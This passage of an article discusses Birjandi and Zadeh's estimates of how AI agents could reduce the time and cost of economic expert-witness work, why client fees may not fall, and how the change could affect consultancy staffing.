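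A senior economist would then traditionally repeat the whole analysis from scratch as a check. Birjandi and Zadeh estimate that AI agents could save 85 to 95% of the time this takes, though an economist would still have to review the agents' findings. For the event study itself, they estimate a saving of 60 to 75%. This is less than "days to an hour" implies, presumably because people still make choices about method and review the result.

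Their figures allow a rough calculation of what a client could save. They estimate that AI could do 55 to 65% of the work in a securities fraud case. If AI can do 60% of the work in a $300,000 engagement and saves 70% of the time spent on that part, the cost falls by 42%, to $174,000.

Expert witness fees have risen instead, from an average of $200 an hour in 2006 to $451 in 2024, an increase of about 45% after inflation. Birjandi and Zadeh doubt that clients will see lower bills soon. An invoice doesn't show where AI saved time. Clients choose experts whose methods have survived challenges in court, and for some kinds of case there are only a few. A client who depends on an expert's testimony also has reason not to dispute the bill. Even $25 million in expert fees is a small part of what a large monopoly case can cost the loser, so demand for experts should be inelastic for the same reason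 as demand for AI calls in the accounting example.

Only one firm's figures show what has happened to jobs. Charles River Associates, a listed consultancy, had 5.8% fewer consultants in its 2024 financial year, but revenue per consultant rose from about $621,000 to $727,000, so total revenue grew by about 10%. Birjandi and Zadeh interpret this as AI replacing consultants, but 2024 is early for that, since Claude Code only came out in 2025. Higher rates or a few big cases could have produced the same numbers.

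They expect the experts who testify to gain, and their fees may rise, while analysts and economists with five to ten years' experience lose out. A court will accept a regression run by software if a qualified person can defend it under cross-examination. The number of lawsuits limits the demand for event studies, though cheaper analysis could lead to more lawsuits. For example, economists could use AI to screen thousands of pension plans for excessive fees and give law firms a list of cases worth bringing.
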